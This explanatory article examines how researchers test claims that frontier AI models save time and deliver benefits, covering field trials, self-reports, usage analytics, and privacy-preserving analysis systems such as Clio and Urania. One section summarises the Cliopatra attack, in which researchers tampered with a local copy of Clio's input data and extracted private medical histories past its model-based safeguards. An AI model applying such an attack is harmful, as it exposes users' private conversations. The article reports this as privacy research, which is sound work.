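# Measuring whether frontier AI models deliver their claimed benefits in real use

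## What would show that a benefit was delivered?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers say the models save working time, help students learn, speed up research and improve health care. A launch claim is a claim of this kind that a developer makes about a model around its release. Since 2023, economists, statistical agencies and the developers themselves have been trying to find out how far such claims hold in ordinary use. Their methods differ considerably in what they can establish.

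One promised benefit is saved time. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, attribute 40 to 60 minutes of saved time per active day to AI, or about 8% to 12.5% of an eight-hour day. The figure comes from OpenAI's own survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, and the survey had no comparison group of workers without the tool. It is good evidence that these workers believe they saved time. Showing that they did save time, and that anybody gained from it, requires other evidence.

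### From capability to outcome

For an AI model to help a housing office's tenants, for example, it must first be able to write them a correct letter. The staff must then use it for their letters, and the letters must take less time or be better than before. The office must use any time saved to give more or better answers. Finally, someone must end up better off, such as a tenant whose boiler works again a week sooner.

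Letters are the office's output, which is what the work produces, and working boilers are the outcome, which is what the work is for. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that appears at the next, and it may be far below 100%.

Developers usually test the start of this chain with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* treats such tests as useful but excludes them from impact evaluation, which requires evidence of what changed where people used the system. Whether people use a model is a separate question, and estimates depend on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several American surveys. About 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals reported in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.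 Both figures can be right, since people can use chatbots for work even if their employer has not officially adopted AI.

Heavy use does not establish that the work went faster. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that companies in the top 10% of AI usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens (the word fragments that models produce) per active user as typical companies. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* describes this measure as a proxy for depth of use. But a clerk who has to ask the model five times before a letter is right generates more tokens than one who gets it on the first attempt.

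OpenAI's companion paper also compared use with revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, pointed to a small table in the paper showing that companies whose staff used ChatGPT more intensively did not have meaningfully higher revenue per employee, after controlling for other differences. The revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show that AI fails to raise revenue. It leaves the later links of the chain untested. Three of the companion paper's five authors work for OpenAI, and OpenAI paid the other two, both academics, as contractors.

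Even when AI makes one task faster, the work can still be held up at the next step. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. The same is true of a clerk whose letters need a supervisor's signature.

Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, therefore recommend testing the links in order. For an AI helpline for pregnant women, one of their examples, an evaluator would first compare its answers with those of experts, then check whether callers engage with it, whether it changes what they know or do, and finally whether their health improves. Testing in this order can spare the funder a long trial, because a helpline that nobody uses will not improve anybody's health. But even if thousands of women use it, their health may be no better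 than it would have been without it.

### The counterfactual, and five ways to estimate it

The hard part of showing a benefit is establishing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people, or the same work, without the model. Nobody can observe this, so every method has to use a substitute. Comparing the office's reply times before and after the tool arrived is a poor substitute, because they may have fallen for another reason, such as fewer boilers breaking in summer. Evaluators also need to specify what people would have used without the model. If the clerks already used a free chatbot on their phones, the new tool's benefit is only what it adds to that. The UK government advises evaluators to document existing practice precisely before an AI system is introduced, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

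Researchers have relied mainly on five kinds of evidence.

Usage analytics is the automated analysis of records of how people use a model, with results reported only for groups. It captures what people did with the model on a scale that no survey can reach; OpenAI alone counted more than 7 million workplace seats in late 2025. However, the records cover only the conversation. If a clerk uses a model to draft a letter, the records do not include the version the clerk finally sent or show how the clerk would have spent the afternoon without the model.

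A self-report is a user's own estimate of time saved, value gained or quality improved. Users know about parts of their job that no software records, but they have to imagine what would have happened without AI. In March 2026 the US Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI in the previous week how many additional hours they would have needed without it. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 31% put the saving at one to two hours and 25% at less than an hour, while 10% saw no saving and 3% said that AI had made their work take longer. People can get such estimates badly wrong. In 2025 the research group METR found that experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

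In a field trial, researchers randomly choose which workers, students or patients get an AI tool in their ordinary setting. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the tool. *AI and jobs* (2025) contrasts field trials with laboratory experiments, which also use random assignment and isolate mechanisms better, but reveal less about behaviour in an actual workplace. Where withholding a tool is impractical, the UK government suggests randomising when people get it, or who receives training and encouragement to use it. The main weakness of field trials for AI is that they are slow. Recruitment, use and analysis each take months, and by the end the developer has usually replaced the model.

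Staggered difference-in-differences compares changes in groups that adopt a tool at different dates. Suppose one team in the housing office gets the tool in March and another in September. Between February and June, the first team goes from 20 letters per clerk per day to 26, and the second from 20 to 23. The first team gained six letters and the second gained three without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is three letters per clerk per day. The method works on roll-outs that nobody designed as an experiment, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could use it to study 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm. However, the estimate is valid only if both teams would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If the manager gave it first to the most energetic team, the estimate is too high. The simplest versions of the calculation also use early adopters as a comparison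 group for later ones, which distorts the result if the early adopters are still getting better at using the tool.

National statistics, especially output per hour worked, cover everyone and do not depend on AI companies for data, but it is hard to tell how much of a change in them is due to AI. Output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco attributes 1.3 points of that 2.5% to greater capital investment and heavier use of labour and equipment, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). The rest cannot simply be credited to AI, and AI may also have contributed to the 1.3 points, because part of the investment went into data centres. Productivity booms can also take time to recognise. The San Francisco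 Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) notes that economists recognised the computer boom of the 1990s only when it was well under way.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

People who receive a tool in a field trial do not always use it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example with 200 people, of whom 100 are in the treatment group, and only 80 of those take up the treatment. Comparing the 80 with the other 120 undoes the randomisation, because it moves the 20 who declined into the comparison group, and they are probably not a random subset. They may be busier, or more sceptical, or have jobs in which the tool is useless. The distortion that arises when the people who enter a group differ from those who stay out is called a selection effect.

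The safe comparison is between the two groups as chance made them. It gives the effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Those who never took up the tool dilute it. To recover the effect of use, one divides:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share of users in the group with the offer − share of users in the group without it)

If 100 people are offered a tool, they might save an average of one hour a week compared with a group that wasn't offered it. If 80 of them use the tool and nobody in the other group does, the average effect of using it is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 hours a week. This estimate applies to people who used the tool because they were offered it, and it assumes that the offer had no effect on those who didn't use it.

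The estimated effect of giving workers an AI tool can be much smaller than the estimated effect of using it regularly. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a trial at 66 large firms that gave half of 7,137 workers Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office programs. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), three from Microsoft and one from Harvard, analysed activity records from Microsoft's own products in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. Receiving a licence cut the time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For workers whom the licence led to use Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimate is 3.6 hours. The ratio of these figures implies that the licence turned only about 36% of recipients into regular users. The larger figure also assumes that Copilot saved no email time for people who used it less often. If it saved them a little, 3.6 hours is an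 overestimate.

The tools in that trial are now old, but the distinction between the effect of offering a tool and the effect of using it still matters. A firm that buys licences for everyone should expect something like the effect of the offer, while a worker deciding whether to take up the tool cares about the effect of use. OpenAI's 40 to 60 minutes is at best an effect of use, and it is per active day. For someone who uses ChatGPT on two days out of five, that is 80 to 120 minutes a week, or 3.3% to 5% of a 40-hour week.

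### What a faster task does to total hours

A similar dilution happens inside the job. Suppose the housing office has 100 staff on 40-hour weeks, 4,000 hours in all. Drafting letters takes up 20% of everyone's job, or eight hours each. A new tool halves drafting time, and half the staff use it. Each of these 50 people saves four hours, which makes 200 hours, or 5% of the total:

0.5 (time saved on the task) × 0.2 (task's share of the job) × 0.5 (share of staff using the tool) = 0.05

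So a tool that makes drafting twice as fast saves at most 5% of the office's hours, and only if its users rely on it for every letter. Even a tool that wrote letters instantly would save only 10%. The office would do better to find other tasks for the tool or persuade the remaining staff to use it.

Someone also has to read what the model wrote. The table shows how the 5% changes when each user spends part of the week checking and correcting drafts.

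| Checking time per user per week | Net saving per user | Net saving in total staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 5% |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 3.75% |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 2.5% |
| 4 hours | None | 0% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours lost | −5% |

The last row has the same proportions as an example in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, in which a tool saves five minutes of writing and adds ten minutes of review. The person who does the checking may also not be the one who saved the time. The Decoder cites a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of workers had received plausible-looking but thin AI-generated work in the past month, and each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. The sender of such work can honestly report saving time even though the office as a whole saved none.

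The calculation counts only hours spent on work the office already did, so it leaves out the benefit of being able to do new tasks. In OpenAI's survey, 75% of workers said that AI let them complete tasks they previously could not. Because there is no earlier time to compare, this benefit never appears as hours saved, however valuable it is.

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming collect the corresponding figures for the United States as a whole in a quarterly survey. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their results for the second quarter of 2026: 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted with 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of them. If users work average hours, that is about 5.6% of their own time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. These figures are again self-reported, and they are averages over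 very different people. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer and found that the 9% of workers who report saving eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved. A study that recruits too many or too few of these people will get the average badly wrong.

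## How can a company study conversations without reading them?

Usage records cover far more people than any survey and do not depend on memory. They contain the user's request, the model's draft and every change the user asked for.

The same detail makes the records sensitive. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Clio* that about 10% of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Removing names does not make such text anonymous. Northeastern University (2026) reports that a researcher named Li identified a scientist in interview transcripts that Anthropic had released without names, and had some initial results within a day. Anthropic replied that the interviewees had known their answers would become public, but people who ask a chatbot about a debt or a rash have not agreed to have their conversations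 published.

Employees also cannot easily read the records on the public's behalf, because users send millions of messages a day and some of the content is distressing. Developers therefore use automated systems in which AI models read the records.

### The steps of Clio

Anthropic has published the fullest description of such a system, which it introduced as Clio in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic built it on two of the company's models at the time, the small Claude 3 Haiku and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For research, the system samples conversations at random from personal accounts and leaves out business customers.

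Suppose a housing clerk with a personal account asks Claude to write a letter to Daniel Reed of 14 Harbour Street, Swansea, apologising that the boiler has been broken since 3 November. The clerk mentions that there is a newborn in the flat. Claude writes the letter, and the clerk then asks for a warmer tone.

Clio begins by extracting attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of messages. For others, Haiku receives the whole conversation and a question, such as what task the user wants done. It is instructed to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For example, the answer might be "The task is to draft a letter apologising to a tenant for a delayed heating repair." The next steps use this answer instead of the conversation.

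Another model then converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby positions, so the clerk's sentence is close to one describing a letter about a leaking roof and far from one describing an error in a computer program.

Next, Clio sorts the positions into groups with a standard method called k-means clustering. The method starts with k provisional centres and assigns every sentence to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Analysts choose k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the values of k it uses secret because they would help people who coordinate abuse keep their activity too small to form a visible cluster. The method produces k groups even if the material has no natural boundaries.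 Conversations mostly have none, so the division between letters about repairs and letters about rent, for example, is partly arbitrary.

For each cluster, Sonnet then receives 50 random sentences from the cluster and the 50 sentences outside it closest to its centre, and writes a name and short description that fit only the first set. The clerk's cluster might be named "Draft letters to tenants about repairs".

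Nobody can take in thousands of such names, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It divides the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, has Sonnet propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates and assigns every cluster to the category that fits best. Then it renames the categories according to what they now contain, and repeats the process one level up. The number of categories is meant to shrink by about the same factor at every step:

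size of a level ÷ size of the level below = (number of top categories ÷ number of base clusters)^(1/(L − 1))

where L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories. The clerk's cluster might end up under "Write correspondence for property management", and that in turn under "Draft business documents". An analyst sees these names, the share of conversations under each and breakdowns by other facets, such as language.

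### What keeps the tenant's name out

The first of Clio's four layers of privacy protection is the instruction to write summaries without private details. If Haiku follows it, the summary will leave out Daniel Reed's name, the address and the date.

If Haiku mistakenly leaves the name in, Clio may still discard the whole cluster, because it keeps only clusters with a minimum number of conversations and of different accounts. Without the account minimum, one busy clerk could fill a cluster alone. Sonnet is also instructed to leave private information out when it describes a cluster. Finally, a model audits every finished description and removes clusters that still contain private information.

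Anthropic uses a scale from 1 to 5 to measure how well the layers work, and counts 3 or more as acceptable. The table shows how invented versions of the clerk's request score on that scale.

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual | Write to Daniel Reed about the boiler at 14 Harbour Street |
| 2 | A specific group or organisation | Write a letter for the Harbour Street Housing Association |
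| 3 | Someone among several thousand people | Write to a council tenant in Swansea |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of other information | Write to a tenant with a newborn baby and a broken boiler |
| 5 | Nobody | Draft letters to tenants about repairs |

These rules apply when Anthropic studies general usage. When it uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum sizes and the final audit, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see those results. The layers therefore limit what researchers and the public learn, but do not stop the company from examining a particular user.

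### Anthropic's tests of Clio

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the steps by hand, so some people did have to read conversations. They reviewed 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left some out. In a review of 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

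To test the whole chain, the team needed conversations with known topics. It listed 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within them and write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio grouped these into clusters without knowing the categories, then received the list and assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy was 84% on another 19,488 conversations about harmful topics.

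The 94% is therefore a score for sorting conversations into predefined categories. When Clio created the top categories itself, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology.

Synthetic conversations are also easier than real ones in ways that the test cannot reveal. Claude wrote them to fit a topic, and Claude models then summarised them, so any habits of expression the models share would raise the measured accuracy. Real users change the subject, leave out context and use sarcasm. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026), Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, though Clio assigns each conversation to one cluster. Anthropic also warns that the accuracy figures apply only to topics. Nobody has validated them for questions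 about how Claude behaved or how the user felt, which are more relevant to a study of benefits.

Such questions can produce wrong answers without anyone noticing. If a researcher asks for every user's attitude to running, the model will supply one even for somebody who only wanted a book recommendation, perhaps by inferring that they prefer sedentary activities. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow "not applicable" as an answer. It also advises them to use fixed categories when estimating how common something is, because two runs of Clio on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that badly worded questions have produced misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them.

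The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Summaries account for $45.00 of this, naming the clusters for $3.75, and the hierarchy for $0.06. This rough estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes conversations of about 750 English words, with one question per conversation. Each further question that the model answers separately would add as much as $45.

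The team used a model with a set of instructions as an automated auditor, which scored 5,000 real conversations and Clio's output from them for privacy, with lower scores meaning less privacy. The share scoring 1 or 2 fell from about 10% in the raw conversations to about 1.5% in the summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4. On 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, the auditor was right 98% of the time. These results are good evidence that Clio rarely leaks private information by accident. They are weaker evidence about mistakes the summarising and auditing models share, and they do not cover deliberate attempts to cause a leak.

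Cluster descriptions can leak private details when they quote conversations. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026), who works at Adobe, planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and ran them through a much simpler pipeline than Clio. When the descriptions quoted typical conversations, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically deleting anything that looked like contact details or a planted string reduced this to zero. That result is less impressive than it sounds because Mehta wrote the deletion rules with the planted strings in mind. The safeguards also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

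### Fixed categories at OpenAI

OpenAI avoids free-text descriptions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on personal ChatGPT accounts. The sample excluded deleted conversations, logged-out users, users who had opted out of sharing data for training, and users who said they were under 18. Six of the seven authors had a position at OpenAI, which held the data.

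Researchers see only the labels that AI models give each message. An internal tool called Privacy Filter first removes personal details. Models, mainly GPT-5 mini, then choose labels from fixed lists that cover whether the message is for work, what it is about, and whether the user wants information or a finished piece of text. The most detailed list has 333 work activities, mostly from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The models also receive the ten preceding messages, because a message such as "10 more" can't be understood alone.

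This system might label the clerk's request for a warmer tone "work-related", "writing" and "editing text the user provided". None of these labels can contain Daniel Reed's name, even if Privacy Filter misses it. But the labels cannot reveal a use that nobody thought to list, while Clio can give that use its own cluster.

Chatterji and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Anyone can therefore repeat the check. But WildChat users may differ from ChatGPT users, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

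To learn which occupations use ChatGPT for what, the researchers also had an outside company match the accounts of about 130,000 users to publicly available employment data. The matching took place in a data clean room, a secure computing environment in which neither side can see the other's records. A committee of six co-authors and then the outside company had to approve each query. The environment released only results for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample contained 99 anaesthetists, they would be counted in a broader group such as medical professionals. This minimum applied to the employment data and not to the 1.1 million messages.

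### Differential privacy, and what it costs

Reporting only on groups above a minimum size does not always protect people's privacy. Suppose a company reports that 100 users in a town asked about bankruptcy and, after one resident closes an account, that 99 did. Even if both groups meet the minimum, anyone who knows about the closed account can work out that the resident asked about bankruptcy.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. The idea is to imagine running an analysis twice, once with the clerk's conversation and once without it. The results must be so similar that nobody can tell from them which run included the conversation. Formally, for every possible result:

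probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same must hold with the two swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. At ε = 0.04, including the conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely. At ε = 2, it can make it up to 7.4 times as likely. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Adding noise makes counts less precise. With one common type of noise, a simple count is off by 1/ε on average, so at ε = 0.1 the typical error is about 10. That hardly matters for a count of 5,000 letters to tenants, which might come out as 4,991, but it makes a count of 12 useless, because it might come out as 2 or 25.

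Every further statistic about the same conversations also reveals a little more, so publishing more statistics requires more noise. OpenAI now adds such noise to its public statistics on ChatGPT. In the first version, which used 100,000 messages a month, one message could count in 21 breakdowns, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each. The noise therefore had to hide a combined change of √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87, compared with 1.5 for a single breakdown. OpenAI set ε at 2 for each message, so someone who sends hundreds of messages gets much weaker protection than that figure suggests.

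Counts are the easy case. Clio's designers thought it difficult to give a formal guarantee for written descriptions, and Google's Urania is an attempt to do so. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, all at Google, start as Clio does, with a summary and an embedding of each conversation. Then they add noise at three points:

1. The clustering method publishes only noisy centres, so that no single conversation can noticeably move them.
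2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the cluster if the noisy size is below a threshold.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.

A model then writes the description from those keywords alone. It never receives the conversations, so it cannot reveal private details from them. Even if an earlier model fails to follow its instructions, it cannot pass on the name "Daniel Reed", because that name is not on the list of keywords. The total ε is the sum of the values for the three points.

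Urania loses considerable detail. If "boiler" is not among the 200 keywords, no description can mention boilers. The keywords "letter", "tenant" and "repair" fit landlords who write to tenants just as well as tenants who write to landlords, a distinction that matters in a study of who benefits. Rare uses fall below the threshold. Noise can also push an empty cluster above it, and Urania then gives the cluster random keywords and describes conversations that never took place.

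Liu and colleagues could compare Urania only with a simplified imitation of Clio, because Anthropic has not released Clio's code. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators in those tests preferred Urania's summaries to the ones without formal privacy when the keywords came from a general list of frequent terms. But a vague summary can read well, and comparing the summaries that remain reveals little about the topics that are missing.

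With enough data, the noise matters much less. Tucker-Ray and colleagues, also at Google, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. They capped the total ε at 0.04 and dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. About 800 clusters remained, averaging more than 2,500 conversations each, so an error of a few dozen is unimportant. A company with a few thousand users could not get such results at the same level of privacy protection.

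Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so for someone with 50 conversations in the sample, an ε of 0.04 can add up to 2. The guarantee also covers only what Google publishes, and users still have to trust the company with the conversations themselves. Urania is no longer the only method of its kind, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five that offer strict differential privacy.

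### An attack on a copy of Clio

Clio's protection depends on models following their instructions. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outside attacker could defeat it, using a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and public WildChat conversations mixed with synthetic medical chats. An attacker who already knew a few basic facts about the target could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and the attacker's confident answers were almost always right. Automated auditing missed major leaks. The success rate fell when the copy processed more conversations, so 65% is not an estimate of the risk to an average Claude user. The attack does show that several imperfect layers of protection can fail together under a deliberate attack, which Anthropic's own tests had not examined.

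One of the three, Kairouz, works at Google and co-wrote *Urania*, and so has a stake in the rival approach. The other two are at universities. The privacy specialist Ted had found Clio's layers fairly reasonable and held back from criticism because nobody had demonstrated a real risk. Ted wrote about the system publicly once the attack appeared.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. They say the company commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the overall risk and described possible remedies, including better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt these remedies will be enough without a formal guarantee.

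In August 2026 Anthropic published Clio results from its pilot with outside researchers. Its staff had read every cluster description before sharing it. Anthropic also gave the descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and a list of harms to attempt, such as showing that a named person had discussed a bankruptcy. In two weeks the lab identified no users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The higher minimum will make future releases safer but will also remove more of the rare uses from them.

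Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit does not rule out their attack. The lab searched finished descriptions for leaks, while the attack requires someone to interfere with the data beforehand. Anthropic considers such interference possible but impractical, partly because an outsider would not know a study's questions or dates in advance. It also considers a dishonest researcher, who would know both, but assumes that this person could influence only the design of the study. Annamalai and colleagues worry about someone who knows the plans and can also interfere with the data, such as a researcher's acquaintance. Anthropic's published analysis does not cover this case. The audit is reassuring about the descriptions released in August, but it cannot show how safe the system would be if many more researchers used it.

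## What do the companies' usage studies show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a series of studies that use automated analysis to examine what people do with their models. They are good evidence of how much people use the models and for which tasks. Since January 2026, Anthropic has also tried to measure how often its models succeed, which is closer to a benefit but much harder to observe.

### ChatGPT on personal accounts

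*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, uses a sample of 1.1 million conversations that took place between May 2024 and mid-2025. Besides the exclusions described above, the sample leaves out the Business, Enterprise and Education plans, so it includes work only when people did it on a personal account.

Non-work messages rose from 53% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, because total traffic grew from 451 million to about 2.6 billion messages a day. The non-work share rose mainly because existing users changed what they asked for, and less because new users had different interests.

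Writing made up 40% of work messages to ChatGPT in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change their own text. About 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. These shares help researchers decide which benefits to test for, but they don't measure whether users who asked for tutoring learned anything.

The paper goes further and concludes that ChatGPT provides economic value by supporting decisions. Its evidence is that about 49% of messages asked for information or advice, that these messages were growing faster than requests for a finished product, and that they got better ratings from users and from a model that estimates satisfaction. This plausibly describes what people want from ChatGPT, but the study did not measure whether users' decisions improved.

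OpenAI now publishes regular usage statistics called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, again only from personal accounts. It also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's main agent. An agent is a model that carries out many steps with tools, such as opening files and running programs, with little or no human input. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. If a programmer moves from ChatGPT to Codex, the share of programming in these statistics falls, even though the programmer may be using AI more.

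OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure cannot fall, because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried. Someone who makes one picture, dislikes it and never makes another still counts as having broadened their use. Both figures also cover only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks of the sample, which starts with accounts created in mid-October 2025 and ends with activity in May 2026.

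### Companies and agents

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper whose revenue comparison came up earlier, studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise. To compare workers at the same stage, it used 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, all sent in the 26th week after each company joined. The sample includes only companies with an active account that week, so any that gave up sooner are missing.

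The number of output tokens from all enterprise customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among companies that had joined by June 2025, so new customers explain only part of the growth. Forlini noticed that the paper's graph is almost flat from about October to December 2025 and then rises steeply.

Agents have since made token counts harder to interpret. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the tokens that enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT, but Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that only 17.3% of users on company plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days. The share was below 1% on personal plans and close to 100% at OpenAI. A small group can produce most of the tokens because agents generate a lot of text while working through long tasks.

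OpenAI claims that the heaviest-using companies are pulling away from the rest. Its *Enterprise signals* reports that the gap in tokens per active user grew from 2.6 times in January to 8.3 times in June. But OpenAI ranks the companies afresh every month, so the top tenth in June may not be the same companies as in January. The gap can also widen just because some companies switched to agents. An earlier edition, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, put the gap at 3.5 times, but that figure isn't comparable with the later ones because it used companies at the 95th percentile instead of the top 10%.

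Johnston and colleagues also tried to measure how demanding the work had become. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and a model estimated the hours from the text of the request. The figures therefore describe what people asked for, and Codex may have failed at many of these tasks. The share would also rise if people sent more requests, since each user would be more likely to send at least one that passed the threshold. As with the companion paper, OpenAI held the data, employed most of the researchers and paid the two outside academics as contractors.

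### What Anthropic added in 2026

Anthropic's staff produce its series, the Anthropic Economic Index, from the company's own data. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), uses a sample of a million conversations from personal Claude.ai accounts and another of a million records from Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples cover 13 to 20 November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

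Earlier editions sorted conversations by task and by whether users delegated the task to Claude or worked with Claude on it. The January edition added questions that a Claude model answers about each transcript. They cover how complex the task is, what skills it requires, whether it is for work, coursework or personal use, how much autonomy Claude has, and whether Claude succeeds.

Autonomy, which Claude rates from 1 to 5, is how much the user leaves Claude to decide. It differs from delegation because a user can hand over a whole task that involves few decisions, such as translating a letter into Polish. A clerk who asks for a plan to clear the repair backlog leaves Claude much more to decide.

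Claude judged 67% of the Claude.ai conversations successful, but only 49% of the API records. Anthropic suggests this is partly because people in a conversation can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. An API record contains a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude also has less information to judge from.

Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks. In the API data, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai it fell much more slowly. Users choose which tasks to bring, so neither result measures how well Claude would do on tasks in general. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate overstates its ability. When a better model arrives, they may try harder tasks, so the rate can stay the same even though the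 model is doing more for them.

The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), used samples of the same sizes from 5 to 12 February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The earlier users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Those users might have chosen easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, which reduced the difference to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use, the difference was about 4 points.

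This could mean that people learn to use Claude better. But the early users may always have been more skilled, and people who got poor results may have left. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Departures alone can produce a large effect. Suppose 100 clerks sign up, of whom 50 succeed in 80% of their conversations and 50 in only 50%, so the average is 65%. If 40 of the less successful clerks give up, the remaining 60 average 75%:

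(50 × 80% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 60 = 75%

The average has risen by 10 points even though nobody improved. To tell how much of a rise comes from learning and how much from people leaving, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who quit.

The timing of a one-week sample can also skew its results. In the March figures, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, so the combined share stayed at 54%.

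For the June edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with a sample of conversations from every day, which made short-lived peaks visible. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone would have greatly overstated their importance. But Anthropic changed its methods mainly because sessions with its agents, Claude Code and Cowork, increasingly consisted of long tasks that chat transcripts did not capture.

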